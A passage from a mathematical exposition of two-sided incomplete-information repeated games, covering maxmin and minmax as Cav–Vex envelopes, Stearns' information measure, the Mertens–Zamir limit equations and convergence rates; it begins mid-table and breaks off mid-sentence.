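| 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| 0 (k fully disclosed) | −1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |

Partial disclosure by player 2 cannot do better. Since q* lies between 0 and 1/2, its distance from p* is largest at one of these two ends. Hence Vex_q u(p, 1/2) = −max(p*, 1/2 − p*). This is −1/4 at p = 1/4 and p = 3/4 and lower everywhere else. The prior 1/2 is the midpoint of these two beliefs, so player 1 can reach them with equal chances, and

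Cav_p Vex_q u(1/2, 1/2) = −1/4.

Player 1 can use the same lottery as in the one-sided game where partial disclosure was optimal. Suppose the belief moves to 3/4. If player 2 then discloses l, player 1 plays the row that is all zeros with probability 3/4 and loses at most 1/4 per stage. If player 2 keeps l hidden, player 2's best reply is column 4, a bet that k = 1. Player 2 gains an average of 1/2 per stage if the bet is right and loses 1/2 if it is wrong, so player 1's expected loss is again 1/4 per stage.

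Now let player 2 disclose first. Whatever doubt player 2 leaves about l, player 1 can lower the doubt about k to match it, by splitting p = 1/2 into q and 1 − q with equal chances. Suppose player 2 has moved the belief about l to q = 3/4. Player 1 moves p to 3/4 or 1/4. At 3/4 the Top row of the averaged matrix is all zeros, and player 1 plays Top at every stage. At 1/4 the Bottom row is all zeros, and player 1 plays Bottom. The payoff is 0 in both cases, and u is never positive, so player 1 cannot hope for more. This is true for every q, and therefore

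Vex_q Cav_p u(1/2, 1/2) = 0.

Both players prefer to go second. Player 1 gets 0 by replying to player 2's disclosure, but −1/4 by disclosing first. The outer operation corresponds to the player who discloses first, and the inner one to the player who replies. Aumann and Maschler proved that the infinitely repeated game also has a maxmin of −1/4 and a minmax of 0.

Player 1 does not recover the lost 1/4 by acting again later. At p = 1/4 and q = 1/2, both orders of disclosure give −1/4. If player 2 now goes first and leaves l hidden, player 1 would need to raise the doubt about k from 1/4 to 1/2 to match the doubt about l, but no disclosure raises the doubt about k on average.

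### Why disclosing last never hurts

In every game of this type,

Cav_p Vex_q u(p, q) ≤ Vex_q Cav_p u(p, q).

The proof takes three steps.

1. The function Cav_p Vex_q u is convex in q. To see this, fix one way for player 1 to split p into points p_s with probabilities λ_s. The resulting payoff, Σ_s λ_s Vex_q u(p_s, q), is a weighted average of functions that are convex in q, so it is convex in q too. Cav_p takes the largest of these payoffs over all splittings, and the largest of a family of convex functions is convex.
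2. Since Vex_q u is nowhere above u, its concave envelope in p is nowhere above that of u, so Cav_p Vex_q u ≤ Cav_p u.
3. The function Vex_q Cav_p u is by definition the largest function that is convex in q and nowhere above Cav_p u. The first two steps place Cav_p Vex_q u among the functions with these properties, so it cannot be larger.

In the first step, because the types are independent, player 1 can split p in the same ways whatever q is, so the largest payoff at each q comes from the same family of functions.

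A model without repeated play isolates the effect of the order of moves. *Long information design* (Koessler, Laclau and colleagues, 2022) studies two designers with opposed interests who release public evidence about two independent facts, after which a third person makes a decision. The designers do not know the facts. They choose tests whose results everyone sees, and their payoffs depend only on the final beliefs. If u(p, q) is the first designer's payoff at final beliefs p and q, the value of the game is Cav_p Vex_q u when the second designer moves last and Vex_q Cav_p u when the first does. Both functions are already concave in p and convex in q, so applying Cav_p or Vex_q again leaves them unchanged. Adding earlier rounds therefore does not change the value, which depends only on who moves last.

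Koessler and colleagues give an example with two lobbyists and a journalist. Each lobbyist can either prove the facts completely or stay silent, and the first lobbyist gets 1 if exactly one of them discloses and 0 otherwise. If the first lobbyist moves last, the payoff is 1, because the first can do the opposite of what the second did. If the second lobbyist moves last, copying the first gives 0. If they move simultaneously, each tosses a coin and the expected payoff is 1/2. Koessler and colleagues prove that the value of simultaneous disclosure lies between the two sequential values, though not necessarily strictly between them. With the payoff function of Mertens and Zamir's game, the simultaneous value is −1/4, the same as when player 2 moves last. Player 2 does not need to see what player 1 has disclosed, because tossing a coin between full disclosure and silence leaves an average gap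 of p*/2 + (1/2 − p*)/2 = 1/4, whatever p* is.

The order is sometimes irrelevant. In the earlier game where the matrix depends only on whether the types are equal, player 1 never gains by disclosing k and player 2 always does best to disclose l fully, so both orders give p(1 − p). The two orders give different values when one player's best disclosure changes with the belief about the other player's type. Such games are not rare, and they do not need specially shaped payoffs. Renault points out that every continuous function of p and q is the limit of non-revealing value functions of finite games. If the two envelopes conflict for some continuous function, they therefore also conflict, to within an arbitrarily small error, in some repeated game with finitely many actions.

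## What each player can guarantee in an endless game

In the game of Mertens and Zamir, player 1 gets −1/4 by disclosing first and 0 by disclosing second. In an endless game neither player can be sure of going second, so each can guarantee only what disclosing first would bring. Aumann, Maschler and Stearns proved this for all games with independent types and full monitoring. For every pair of priors,

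maxmin = Cav_p Vex_q u(p, q) and minmax = Vex_q Cav_p u(p, q).

The game therefore has a uniform value at (p, q) exactly when these two numbers are equal. Sorin traces the theorem to the 1967 report to the disarmament agency, which includes a chapter by Stearns alone that introduced a measure of the information in a strategy.

Only the maxmin needs its own proof, because exchanging the players' roles turns that proof into one for the minmax. The proof must show that player 1 has a single strategy that guarantees Cav_p Vex_q u in every sufficiently long game, and that player 2 can answer any strategy of player 1 with one that keeps the long-run average payoff at or below that amount.

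### How player 1 secures the maxmin

If player 1 ignores k, the weights on player 1's types stay at p, and player 1 faces one matrix for each type of player 2,

G^l(p) = Σ_k p_k G^{kl},

and player 2 knows which of them applies. This is the one-sided game with the roles reversed, and player 1 can guarantee its value, Vex_q u(p, q), with Blackwell's approachability strategy.

The running averages now have floors instead of caps. The floors come from a line or plane that touches the convex envelope from below at q. Its height at the point where type l is certain is the floor for type l. Player 1 keeps the average payoff under each matrix G^l(p) at or above its floor, up to an error that shrinks to zero over time.

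Player 1 can do this at every p, so by splitting first, player 1 can guarantee the concave envelope, Cav_p Vex_q u(p, q). If the split leads to p_s, player 1 then ignores k and plays the approachability strategy for the matrices G^l(p_s).

Over n stages, player 1's expected average payoff falls short of Cav_p Vex_q u(p, q) by at most 2M/√n, where M is the length of the longest payoff vector. Player 1 does not need to know player 2's strategy or notice when player 2 discloses l.

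### The guarantee in the running game

At the prior (1/2, 1/2), player 1 should split p into 1/4 and 3/4. If the draw leads to 3/4, the payoffs averaged over k with weights 3/4 and 1/4 are as follows.

| Row | Type of player 2 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | l = 1 | −1/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| Top | l = 2 | 3/4 | −3/4 | 3/4 | −3/4 |
| Bottom | l = 1 | −3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | −3/4 |
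| Bottom | l = 2 | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 |

Here Vex_q u(3/4, q) = −1/4 for every q, so both floors are −1/4. Top never gives less than −1/4 if l = 1, and Bottom never gives less than −1/4 if l = 2. Player 1 does not know l, so he keeps a running total for each possible l. At every stage, he adds to each total the payoff in the table for that l, plus 1/4. If the total for l = 1 is negative, he plays Top. If the total for l = 2 is negative, he plays Bottom. If neither is negative, he can play either row.

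Neither account ever falls below −1/2:

- In every row and column the payoffs for the two types add up to at least −1/2. With 1/4 added to each, the sum of the accounts never falls, so they cannot both be negative.
- While an account is negative, player 1 plays the row that keeps it from falling further.
- An account that is not negative loses at most 1/2 in one stage.

Player 1's expected average over n stages is therefore at least −1/4 − 1/(2n), against either type of player 2 and any sequence of columns. If the draw leads to 1/4 instead, the two rows swap roles.

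In this game, player 2 can guarantee 0, the minmax, by ignoring l and tossing a fair coin at every stage to choose between columns 1 and 2. This makes the expected payoff 0 in every row of every matrix.

### How much information a strategy contains

The other half of the theorem has to deal with every strategy of player 1, including strategies that postpone disclosure for a very long time or make it depend on what player 2 does. Stearns' measure handles all of them at once. With P_t(k) again standing for player 2's belief in type k after t stages, the information in a strategy σ of player 1 is

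I(σ) = sup_τ E[ Σ_t Σ_k (P_{t+1}(k) − P_t(k))² ],

where the sum over t runs over all stages and the supremum is over all strategies τ of player 2. This is the largest expected total of squared movements in the belief about k that player 2 can bring about. The bound on squared movements from the one-sided game still applies, so I(σ) is at most Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k).

With two equally likely types, I(σ) is 0 if player 1 ignores k, 1/8 for the split into 1/4 and 3/4, and its upper bound of 1/2 if player 1 fully reveals k.

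The supremum over τ matters when player 1's strategy reacts to player 2. For example, player 1 might ignore k until player 2 plays column 1, and then reveal it fully. If player 2 never plays column 1, player 2's belief about k never changes. But player 2 can learn k by playing column 1 once, so I(σ) = 1/2.

Player 2 does not need to use l to find how much information σ contains. Renault notes that the supremum stays the same if τ ranges only over deterministic plans that ignore l. Any other strategy of player 2 amounts to a lottery over such plans, because player 1 cannot see l. The expected movement under the lottery is the average over its plans, so at least one plan does as well as the lottery. Player 2 can therefore learn nearly everything that σ will ever disclose while revealing nothing about l.

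### How player 2 holds player 1 to the maxmin

Suppose that player 2 knows σ. Choose a small number η > 0. Player 2 replies as follows.

1. By the definition of the supremum, there are a plan that ignores l and a number N such that the expected squared movements over the first N stages total at least I(σ) − η. Player 2 follows this plan for N stages. The belief about l stays at q.
2. Player 2 computes the belief P_N from σ and the record of play.
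3. Player 2 now uses l for the first time, splitting q into points q_s at which the average of u(P_N, q_s) is Vex_q u(P_N, q).
4. From then on player 2 ignores l again and plays an optimal column mixture of the matrix averaged with P_N and q_s.

After stage N, the expected sum of the remaining squared movements is at most η, whatever player 2 does. If some continuation made this sum larger, player 2 could follow the plan for N stages and then switch to that continuation, and the expected total would exceed I(σ). This holds even if the continuation depends on l.

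Since P_t(k) is a martingale, the expected squared distance between P_t(k) and P_N(k) is the sum of the expected squared changes in between, so it is at most η at every later stage t. The expected distance itself is at most √η. Two things can then raise the payoff at a later stage above u(P_N, q_s). The belief may have drifted away from P_N, and player 1's row may depend on k. With K types, and M now standing for the largest payoff in absolute value, each of these adds at most MK√η in expectation. The expected payoff at every stage after N is therefore at most

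E[Vex_q u(P_N, q)] + 2MK√η.

The average of P_N is p. Since Cav_p Vex_q u is concave in p and at least Vex_q u everywhere, the expectation in this formula is at most Cav_p Vex_q u(p, q). Player 2 can make η arbitrarily small.

The proof for one informed player used only the fact that a belief must move little per stage in a long game. That would not be enough here, because a belief can move by tiny steps over thousands of stages and still end up far from where it started. If player 2 disclosed l at the start, player 1 could use this slow movement to adjust player 2's belief about k to the new belief about l, which is the advantage of disclosing second. By waiting until stage N, player 2 ensures that player 1 can barely move the belief about k any further, quickly or slowly.

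Player 1 may also disclose k a little at a time without ever finishing. Suppose the probability player 2 assigns to type 1 starts at 1/2 and moves up or down by 1/4, then by 1/8, then by 1/16 and so on, each time with equal chances. The expected squared movements add up to 1/12 for each type, so I(σ) = 1/6. After five moves, the expected squared movements still to come add up to less than 0.0001 per type, and the belief will on average end up less than 0.01 away from its current value. Player 2 never learns k for certain, but has little reason to wait any longer.

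### An attempt to make player 2 go first

Player 1 could try to avoid this reply by not disclosing k until player 2 has disclosed l. If this worked, it would bring 0 in the running game. Suppose player 1 chooses a row by coin toss at each stage until player 2 plays column 1 or column 2. Player 1 then guesses that l = 1 if it was column 1 and l = 2 if it was column 2, and from then on plays the row that is all zeros for k and the guessed l. This strategy works if player 2 plays column 1 when l = 1 and column 2 when l = 2.

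But player 2 can play column 1 at the first stage whatever l is. At the second stage player 1 plays Top if k = 1 and Bottom if k = 2, which reveals k, but player 2's column has revealed nothing about l. If l = 1, player 1 guessed right and gets 0 at every later stage. If l = 2, player 1 guessed wrong, and player 2 can win 1 at every later stage by playing column 2. Player 1 gets −1/2 on average, less than the −1/4 that player 1 can guarantee.

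A more cautious player 1 would notice the trick once column 2 appears, but by then player 2 knows k. The rest is a game in which only player 2 has a secret, and player 1 can secure no more than −1/2 in it because Vex_q u is −1/2 at p = 0 or 1 and q = 1/2. Player 1 cannot distinguish a real disclosure from an imitation when the imitation takes player 2 only a few stages.

Player 1 can do the same to player 2, and this is how player 1 defends the minmax. If player 2 commits to a strategy in the running game, player 1 can ignore k for long enough to learn nearly everything the strategy will reveal about l. Player 1 then splits p = 1/2 so that the uncertainty about k matches the remaining uncertainty about l, which brings the average payoff close to 0.

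### Why waiting costs nothing

While drawing out information, player 2 may play badly, and each of the first N stages may cost as much as the largest payoff M. Over n stages this raises the average by at most 2MN/n, which goes to 0 because N is fixed. If M = 1 and N = 1,000, for example, the effect on the average over a million stages is at most 0.002. The expected average over n stages is thus at most

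Cav_p Vex_q u(p, q) + 2MK√η + 2MN/n.

For any ε > 0, player 2 can choose η so that the second term is below ε/2, and the third term is then below ε/2 for all large n. The same reply therefore works in every sufficiently long game, as Laraki and Sorin's definition of defending a number requires.

However, both the reply and N depend on σ. Player 1 can plan to ignore k for a thousand, a million or a billion stages and then disclose it. In an endless game, player 2 can outlast any one of these strategies, but no single N is large enough for all of them. Without knowing σ, player 2 cannot tell whether a long silence means that player 1 will disclose nothing more. Player 2 can therefore defend the maxmin without being able to guarantee it.

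The same dependence limits what the argument implies for games of known length. In a game of n stages, player 1 can plan to disclose k at stage n/2. Player 2 then spends half the game waiting for the disclosure, however large n is, so the term 2MN/n does not vanish and the defence gives no upper bound on v_n. The two guarantees do apply to games of known length, and they place v_n between the maxmin and the minmax, up to an error of order 1/√n. In the running game at the prior (1/2, 1/2), v_n lies between −1/4 − 1/(2n) and 0.

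*Minmax and maxmin of repeated games with incomplete information* (Mertens and Zamir, 1980) extended the theorem to games in which the players may observe each other's actions imperfectly, through signals that do not depend on the types.

### When a uniform value exists

The shape of u sometimes shows that Cav_p Vex_q u and Vex_q Cav_p u are equal. If u is concave in p for every q, the game has a uniform value of Vex_q u at every prior. The minmax is Vex_q u because Cav_p u = u. The maxmin is the concave envelope of Vex_q u in p, so it is at least Vex_q u. It also cannot exceed the minmax, so the two are equal. Player 1 has no reason to disclose anything, and player 2 discloses as if only player 2 had a secret.

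If u is convex in q for every p, the uniform value is Cav_p u, by the same argument with the roles exchanged. The one-sided theorem is the special case in which the payoffs do not depend on l, so u is constant in q and therefore convex in q.

Sometimes the payoff matrices show that one of these conditions holds. Suppose one row is at least as good for player 1 as every other row, in every matrix and against every column. Player 1 can then always play this row, and u(p, q) is its smallest entry in the averaged matrix. Each entry is linear in p, so the smallest is concave in p and the game has a uniform value. A column that is always at least as good for player 2 as the others has the same effect, because u is then the largest entry of that column. Each of its entries is linear in q, so the largest is convex in q.

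The game whose payoffs depend only on whether the types are equal meets the first condition, so its uniform value is Vex_q u = p(1 − p).

A game can also have a uniform value when neither condition holds. Suppose the players play two matrix games at every stage and add up the payoffs, where one game's matrix depends only on k and the other's only on l. If f(p) and g(q) are the non-revealing values of the two games, then u(p, q) = f(p) + g(q), and both the maxmin and the minmax equal Cav f(p) + Vex g(q), whatever the shapes of f and g. Each player's best way to reveal information is then the same for every belief about the other's type, so choosing a strategy second brings no advantage.

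### The running game at every prior

Neither condition holds in the running game, where u(p, q) = −|p* − q*| and p* and q* are the doubts about k and l. At q = 0, u is −p*, which is not concave in p. At p = 1/2, u is q* − 1/2, which is not convex in q.

At q = 1/2, u equals p* − 1/2, which is concave in p. Concavity at this one q is not enough to give the game a value at (1/2, 1/2). The condition has to hold for every q because player 2 can change the belief about l. If player 2 discloses l, the belief jumps to 0 or 1, where u is convex in p and player 1 gains by disclosing k.

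The minmax has a simple formula at every prior. The concave envelope Cav_p u(p, q) is 0 if p* ≥ q* and p* − q* otherwise. As a function of q, it is 0 at both ends and lowest at q = 1/2, where it equals p* − 1/2. Its convex envelope consists of the two straight lines that join the ends to this lowest point, so

minmax = −q*(1 − 2p*).

The maxmin calculation uses the convex envelope in q, which is Vex_q u(p, q) = −p* − q* max(0, 1 − 4p*). Player 1's best disclosure depends on both p* and q*.

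| Doubts at the start | What player 1 should disclose | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|
| q* at most 1/4 | k in full | −q* |
| q* above 1/4, p* at least 1/4 | enough to lower p* to 1/4 | −1/4 |
| q* above 1/4, p* below 1/4 | nothing | −p* − q* + 4p*q* |

The two numbers are equal only when k is certain, when l is certain, or when q = 1/2 and p* is at most 1/4. In the last case, both players do best to reveal nothing, and the uniform value is p* − 1/2.

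| p* | q* | Maxmin | Minmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/8 |
| 1/8 | 1/2 | −3/8 | −3/8 |
| 1/8 | 1/4 | −1/4 | −3/16 |

With the same eight rows of payoffs, the game has a uniform value at some priors and not at others. At p* = 1/8, it has one if the two types of player 2 are equally likely (q = 1/2), but for any other q strictly between 0 and 1 the minmax exceeds the maxmin, so even a small change in the prior can eliminate the value.

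## The equations that fix the limit of long finite games

In the running game at the prior (1/2, 1/2), the maxmin and the minmax leave the value of a long game of known length anywhere between −1/4 and 0. Mertens and Zamir, who proved in 1971 that v_n converges as n grows, also determined the limit exactly. The convergence is uniform over all priors, and the limit v is the only continuous function that satisfies both of these equations:

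v = Vex_q max{u, v} (the Vex equation)

v = Cav_p min{u, v} (the Cav equation)

The equations depend on the payoff matrices only through the non-revealing value u, so two games with the same u have the same limit even if their matrices differ. Only v satisfies the equations, so they can be used to check a candidate function. They do not give v from u in one step, as the Cav u formula does, because v appears on both sides. According to *Incomplete Information on Two Sides* (2015), the limit also exists when the players see signals about each other's actions instead of the actions themselves, as long as the types do not affect the signals.

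### What the equations mean

Take beliefs p and q at which u is below v. If both players hide their types, player 1 earns only u per stage, so player 1 has to disclose something to earn v. In the Cav equation, min{u, v} equals u at p, so its concave envelope can reach v(p, q) only by averaging over other beliefs. Player 1 can therefore split p into beliefs p_s at which the average of min{u, v} is exactly v(p, q). The average of v over these beliefs is at least v(p, q), because v is never below min{u, v}, and at most v(p, q), because v is concave in p. The two averages are therefore equal, which requires v to be linear in p between the beliefs p_s and u to be at least v at each of them.

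The Vex equation does the same for player 2 where u is above v.

| At the current beliefs | Who has to disclose | Shape of v |
|---|---|---|
| u is below v | Player 1 | Linear in p between beliefs where u ≥ v |
| u is above v | Player 2 | Linear in q between beliefs where u ≤ v |
| u equals v | Neither | No condition |

A disclosure by player 1 can lead to a belief where u is strictly above v. Player 2 then has to disclose, which may lead to a belief where player 1 has to disclose again.

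The equations reproduce the results for simpler games. If player 2 has only one type, there is no q to split, and the Vex equation reduces to v = max{u, v}. So v ≥ u everywhere, min{u, v} = u, and the Cav equation becomes v = Cav u. If the players play two separate matrix games whose payoffs are added, one depending on k and the other on l, then u(p, q) = f(p) + g(q) and the solution is v(p, q) = Cav f(p) + Vex g(q). The Cav equation can be checked by splitting p into beliefs where f touches its envelope. At those beliefs u = Cav f + g, which is at least Cav f + Vex g = v, so min{u, v} = v, and these values average to v(p, q).

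The two bounds from the endless game also follow from these equations. By the Vex equation, v is at least Vex_q u. Since v is concave in p, it is also at least the concave envelope of Vex_q u in p, which is the maxmin. The Cav equation similarly gives the minmax as an upper bound.

### More than the maxmin

In the running example, the equations show that player 1 gets more than the maxmin in a long game of known length. Here u = −|p* − q*|, where p* and q* are the probabilities of the less likely types. We fix p = 1/3 and let q vary from 0 to 1.

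- If q* is at most 1/6, the maxmin is −q*, which is at least −1/6.
- If q* is between 1/6 and 1/2, the distance between 1/3 and q* is at most 1/6, so u is at least −1/6.

Since v is never below the maxmin, max{u, v} is at least −1/6 for every q. Its convex envelope in q is then at least −1/6 too, and by the Vex equation so is v(1/3, q). The game is symmetric, so the same holds at p = 2/3. Player 1 can split 1/2 into 1/3 and 2/3, and therefore

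v(1/2, 1/2) ≥ −1/6.

In the endless game, player 1 can guarantee only −1/4. The beliefs 1/3 and 2/3 are too risky for player 1 there, because player 2 can fully disclose l and leave a gap of 1/3 between p* and q*. In a game of known length, player 1 can close the gap by fully disclosing k in response. This response fails in the endless game because player 1 cannot tell a real disclosure from an imitation.

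### A referee who announces the beliefs

The proof begins with a formula that links the values of games of different lengths. Suppose that at the first stage player 1 uses the row mixture x^k for type k, and player 2 uses the column mixture y^l for type l. Let x̄(i) and ȳ(j) be the overall probabilities of row i and column j, and p(i) and q(j) the posteriors after them. Then

(n + 1) v_{n+1}(p, q) = val { Σ_{k,l} p_k q_l G^{kl}(x^k, y^l) + n Σ_{i,j} x̄(i) ȳ(j) v_n(p(i), q(j)) },

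where val is the value of the one-stage game in which player 1 chooses all the mixtures x^k and player 2 all the mixtures y^l. The first sum is the payoff of the first stage. The second is what the remaining n stages are worth if they start from the new beliefs.

The formula looks as if a referee announced the beliefs p(i) and q(j) after every stage. In the actual game neither player can compute both, because each would need to know the other's strategy. Rosenberg and Sorin point out in *An Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Repeated Games* that announcing the beliefs would not change the values.

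This follows from von Neumann's theorem. Because the finite game has a value, player 1 can guarantee any amount that player 1 can reach against every strategy of player 2 with a reply that depends on that strategy. So suppose player 1 knows player 2's strategy. Player 1 chooses a best reply to the first-stage mixtures y, observes the column j, computes q(j), and continues with an optimal strategy of the n-stage game that starts at (p(i), q(j)). This yields at least the right-hand side of the formula. Exchanging the players' roles shows that (n + 1) v_{n+1} is also at most the right-hand side.

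### A reply that secures the lower bound

Let f be any continuous function of p and q such that

f ≤ Vex_q Cav_p min{u, f}.

Mertens and Zamir's theorem rests on the fact that v_n can fall below such an f by at most a constant divided by √n.

We may assume that f is convex in q, since otherwise we can replace it with F = Vex_q Cav_p min{u, f}, which is convex in q and nowhere below f. Replacing f with F on the right-hand side of the inequality can only raise that side, so F satisfies the same inequality. Any upper bound for F is also one for f. From here on, f is convex in q and f ≤ Cav_p min{u, f}.

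Suppose player 1 knows player 2's strategy. At each stage, with current beliefs p and q, player 1 does the following.

1. If u(p, q) ≥ f(p, q), player 1 leaves p where it is. Otherwise player 1 splits p into beliefs p_s at which the average of min{u, f} is at least f(p, q), and draws one of them by the type-dependent lottery of the splitting lemma.
2. Player 1 then ignores k for this stage and plays an optimal row mixture of the matrix averaged with the new p and the current q.
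3. After seeing player 2's column, player 1 computes the new q and starts again.

Since player 2's strategy is already fixed, the calculation can use the beliefs of an imaginary observer who sees the lottery results as well as the actions.

The first of two quantities to track is the stage payoff. If player 2 ignored l, this payoff would be at least u(p_s, q). By using l, player 2 can lower it by at most M times the expected movement of q at that stage, where M is the largest payoff in absolute value. The same bound, with the roles reversed, limited player 1's use of k in the one-sided game.

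The other is the value of f at the current beliefs. Step 1 moves the beliefs to points p_s at which the average of f is at least f(p, q). Player 2's move then shifts q to new beliefs whose average is the old q, and since f is convex in q, this cannot lower f on average. The expected value of f therefore never falls below its starting value f(p, q).

At every stage, then, the expected payoff is at least f at the prior minus M times the expected movement of q. By the martingale bound from the one-sided game, these movements average at most Σ_l √(q_l(1 − q_l)) / √n per stage. So

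v_n(p, q) ≥ f(p, q) − M Σ_l √(q_l(1 − q_l)) / √n.

Player 1's rule does not depend on n, so it works equally well as a reply in the endless game. There too, no single strategy of player 2 can hold player 1 below f in the long run. Only the last step of the argument differs, because in an endless game player 1 may have a good reply to each strategy of player 2 without having one strategy that is good against them all. This is why the minmax can lie above v.

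### The mirror argument and uniqueness

A symmetric argument for player 2 bounds v_n from above. Suppose a continuous function h satisfies h ≥ Cav_p Vex_q max{u, h}. Player 2 can reply to any known strategy of player 1 by splitting q where u is above h and ignoring l otherwise. Player 1 can then gain only by using k, and v_n exceeds h by at most M Σ_k √(p_k(1 − p_k)) / √n.

Now suppose that v solves both equations. By the Vex equation it is convex in q, and by the Cav equation it equals Cav_p min{u, v}, so it can play the part of f. For the corresponding reasons it can also play the part of h. Both bounds apply to the same function:

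−M Σ_l √(q_l(1 − q_l)) / √n ≤ v_n(p, q) − v(p, q) ≤ M Σ_k √(p_k(1 − p_k)) / √n.

Any solution must therefore be the limit of v_n, and a sequence has only one limit. So the equations have at most one solution.

This estimate has two sides because v_n can exceed its limit when player 1 profits from k before player 2 learns it, and fall below it when player 2 does the same with l. If only player 1 has private information, the lower side is zero and v_n approaches Cav u from above. If both players do, v_n can also start below its limit, as in the running game, where v_1(1/2, 1/2) is −1/2 and the limit is at least −1/6.

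### Why a solution exists

The estimate would be empty if no function satisfied both equations. One way to find a solution is to look at the discounted values v_λ for patient players. They satisfy a recursive formula similar to the one above:

v_λ(p, q) = val { λ g(x, y) + (1 − λ) Σ_{i,j} x̄(i) ȳ(j) v_λ(p(i), q(j)) },

where g(x, y) is the expected payoff of the current stage. Renault notes that all the functions v_λ are Lipschitz with the same constant M, which means that none of them can change faster than M times the change in beliefs. By a standard compactness theorem, some sequence of them with λ going to 0 converges uniformly to a continuous function w. Like each v_λ, the function w is concave in p and convex in q. It turns out to solve both equations.

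For a fixed q, p is called a *corner* if every nontrivial splitting of p lowers the average of w. Every point on a strictly curved stretch of the graph is a corner, but on a straight stretch only the ends can be corners. The main step is to show that w(p, q) ≤ u(p, q) at every corner.

1. Let player 1 use an optimal x in the recursive formula, and let player 2 ignore l and play an optimal column mixture of the averaged matrix at (p, q). Then q does not move, and v_λ(p, q) is at most λ g(x, y) + (1 − λ) Σ_i x̄(i) v_λ(p(i), q).
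2. Since v_λ is concave in p, the sum in this expression is at most v_λ(p, q). Subtracting (1 − λ) v_λ(p, q) from both sides and dividing by λ leaves v_λ(p, q) ≤ g(x, y).
3. Let λ go to 0 along a sequence for which the mixtures x also converge. In the limit, w(p, q) is at most the average of w over the posteriors p(i). At a corner this is possible only if no posterior differs from p, so the limiting x does not use k.
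4. The inequality v_λ ≤ g(x, y) also survives in the limit. Its right-hand side is now the payoff of a non-revealing row mixture against an optimal non-revealing column mixture, which is at most u(p, q).

If p is not a corner, player 1 can split it into corners without changing the average of w. At each corner w ≤ u, so min{u, w} = w, and the average of min{u, w} over the corners is w(p, q). Hence Cav_p min{u, w} is at least w. It is also at most w, because w is concave in p and never below min{u, w}. The two bounds give the Cav equation, and the same argument for player 2 gives the Vex equation.

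By the two bounds above, v_n converges to the solution w, although the construction of w did not involve n-stage games.

Rosenberg and Sorin reach the limit in a related way. They write Φ(α, f) for the value of a one-stage game in which the current payoff has weight α and the future, evaluated by f, has weight 1 − α. Then v_{n+1} = Φ(1/(n + 1), v_n) and v_λ = Φ(λ, v_λ). As the weight on the current payoff goes to zero, both formulas become v = Φ(0, v). This equation barely constrains v, because it contains no payoffs. Every function that is concave in p and convex in q satisfies it, since a player who ignores their type loses nothing when only future beliefs count.

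The payoffs affect the limit only through the rate at which Φ changes as α rises from 0. Rosenberg and Sorin prove that this rate is the value of a game in which the players may use only strategies that are optimal at α = 0. They characterise v by inequalities involving this rate and prove that these are equivalent to Mertens and Zamir's two equations. The function u enters the inequalities because, at a corner, player 1's optimal strategies at α = 0 are exactly the non-revealing ones.

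### The speed of convergence

In the running game at (1/2, 1/2), M = 1 and both sums of square roots equal 1, so v_n is within 1/√n of v. With 10,000 stages, the error is at most 0.01. In many games the error is much smaller. For example, in the one-sided game with the M-shaped graph, v_n(1/2) equals its limit for every n ≥ 2.

No better general rate than 1/√n is possible, as Zamir showed in *On the relation between finitely and infinitely repeated games with incomplete information*. Only player 1 has private information in the example that proves this:

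| | Left, type 1 | Right, type 1 | Left, type 2 | Right, type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Bottom | −3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

Bottom's payoff is always the negative of Top's, so player 1 can guarantee 0 by choosing between them with a fair coin toss. Let p be the probability of type 1. If player 1 ignores k, player 2 can also guarantee 0 by playing Left with probability (2 − p)/4. So u(p) = 0 for every p, and the limit value is 0.

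Player 1 can still win a little at each stage by letting the belief move. For a small step δ, type 1 plays Top with probability 1/2 + δ/(2p), and type 2 with probability 1/2 − δ/(2(1 − p)). Top and Bottom are then equally likely overall, and the belief moves to p + δ after Top and to p − δ after Bottom. The expected payoff is 3δ − 2δ = δ against Left and −δ + 2δ = δ against Right, so Player 1's expected payoff equals the distance the belief moves.

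From p = 1/2, player 1 can repeat this with steps of 1/(2m), where m is a whole number, until the belief reaches 0 or 1, and toss a fair coin from then on. The belief performs a random walk. By Kolmogorov's inequality for martingales, the chance that it has reached either end within t stages is at most t/m². Player 1's average over n stages is therefore at least

(1/(2m)) (1 − n/m²).

With n = 1,200 and m = 60, the step is 1/120 and the average at least 1/180. In general, the best choice of m is close to √(3n), and the average is then about 0.19/√n. Smaller steps would earn too little per stage, and larger ones would reveal the secret too early. Mertens and Zamir later found the exact constant for this game: √n v_n(1/2) tends to 1/√(2π), about 0.40, as n grows. This is the height of the standard normal density at its centre.

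### Many types

The constant in front of 1/√n depends on the number of types. If player 1 has d equally likely types, the sum Σ_k √(p_k(1 − p_k)) equals √(d − 1). With 1,024 types the sum is about 32, and the bound on player 1's extra gain falls below M/10 only after about 102,000 stages.

Neyman's *The Maximal Variation of Martingales of Probabilities and Repeated Games* (2012) replaced this factor with √(2 log d), where log is the natural logarithm. For 1,024 types the new factor is about 3.7, and about 1,400 stages are enough. The new bound is smaller than the old one only when there are four or more types.

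The old bound relies on a limit on the total squared movement of the belief. Neyman's bound instead uses the *entropy* of the prior, H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k, which measures how much there is to learn about the type. Each informative action by the informed player lowers the entropy of the belief on average. By Pinsker's inequality, the expected movement of the belief at a stage is at most the square root of twice the expected fall in entropy at that stage. The expected falls sum to at most H(p), so the total expected movement over n stages is at most √(2nH(p)). With d types, H(p) is at most log d. The bound remains useful with infinitely many types, provided the entropy is finite.

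Neyman states the result for games with one informed player. The two-sided estimate uses only the total movement of each belief, so the same factors can replace the sums on both sides.

He also showed that the growth with √(log d) is unavoidable for games of at least log₂ d stages. The proof combines several copies of Zamir's game. Player 1 has an independent random type in each copy, so ℓ copies give 2^ℓ types in all. At each stage both players choose an action in every copy, and player 1 also chooses which copy counts. Player 1 can spend n/ℓ stages on each copy and use new private information in each, which gives an average payoff of order √(ℓ/n).

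### Discounting and other weights

The replies in the proof keep the expected payoff of every single stage close to v, apart from the movement of a belief. They therefore work for any way of weighting the stages, as long as no stage weighs much. Let stage t have weight θ_t, with the weights adding up to 1, and let v_θ be the value of that game. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality now gives

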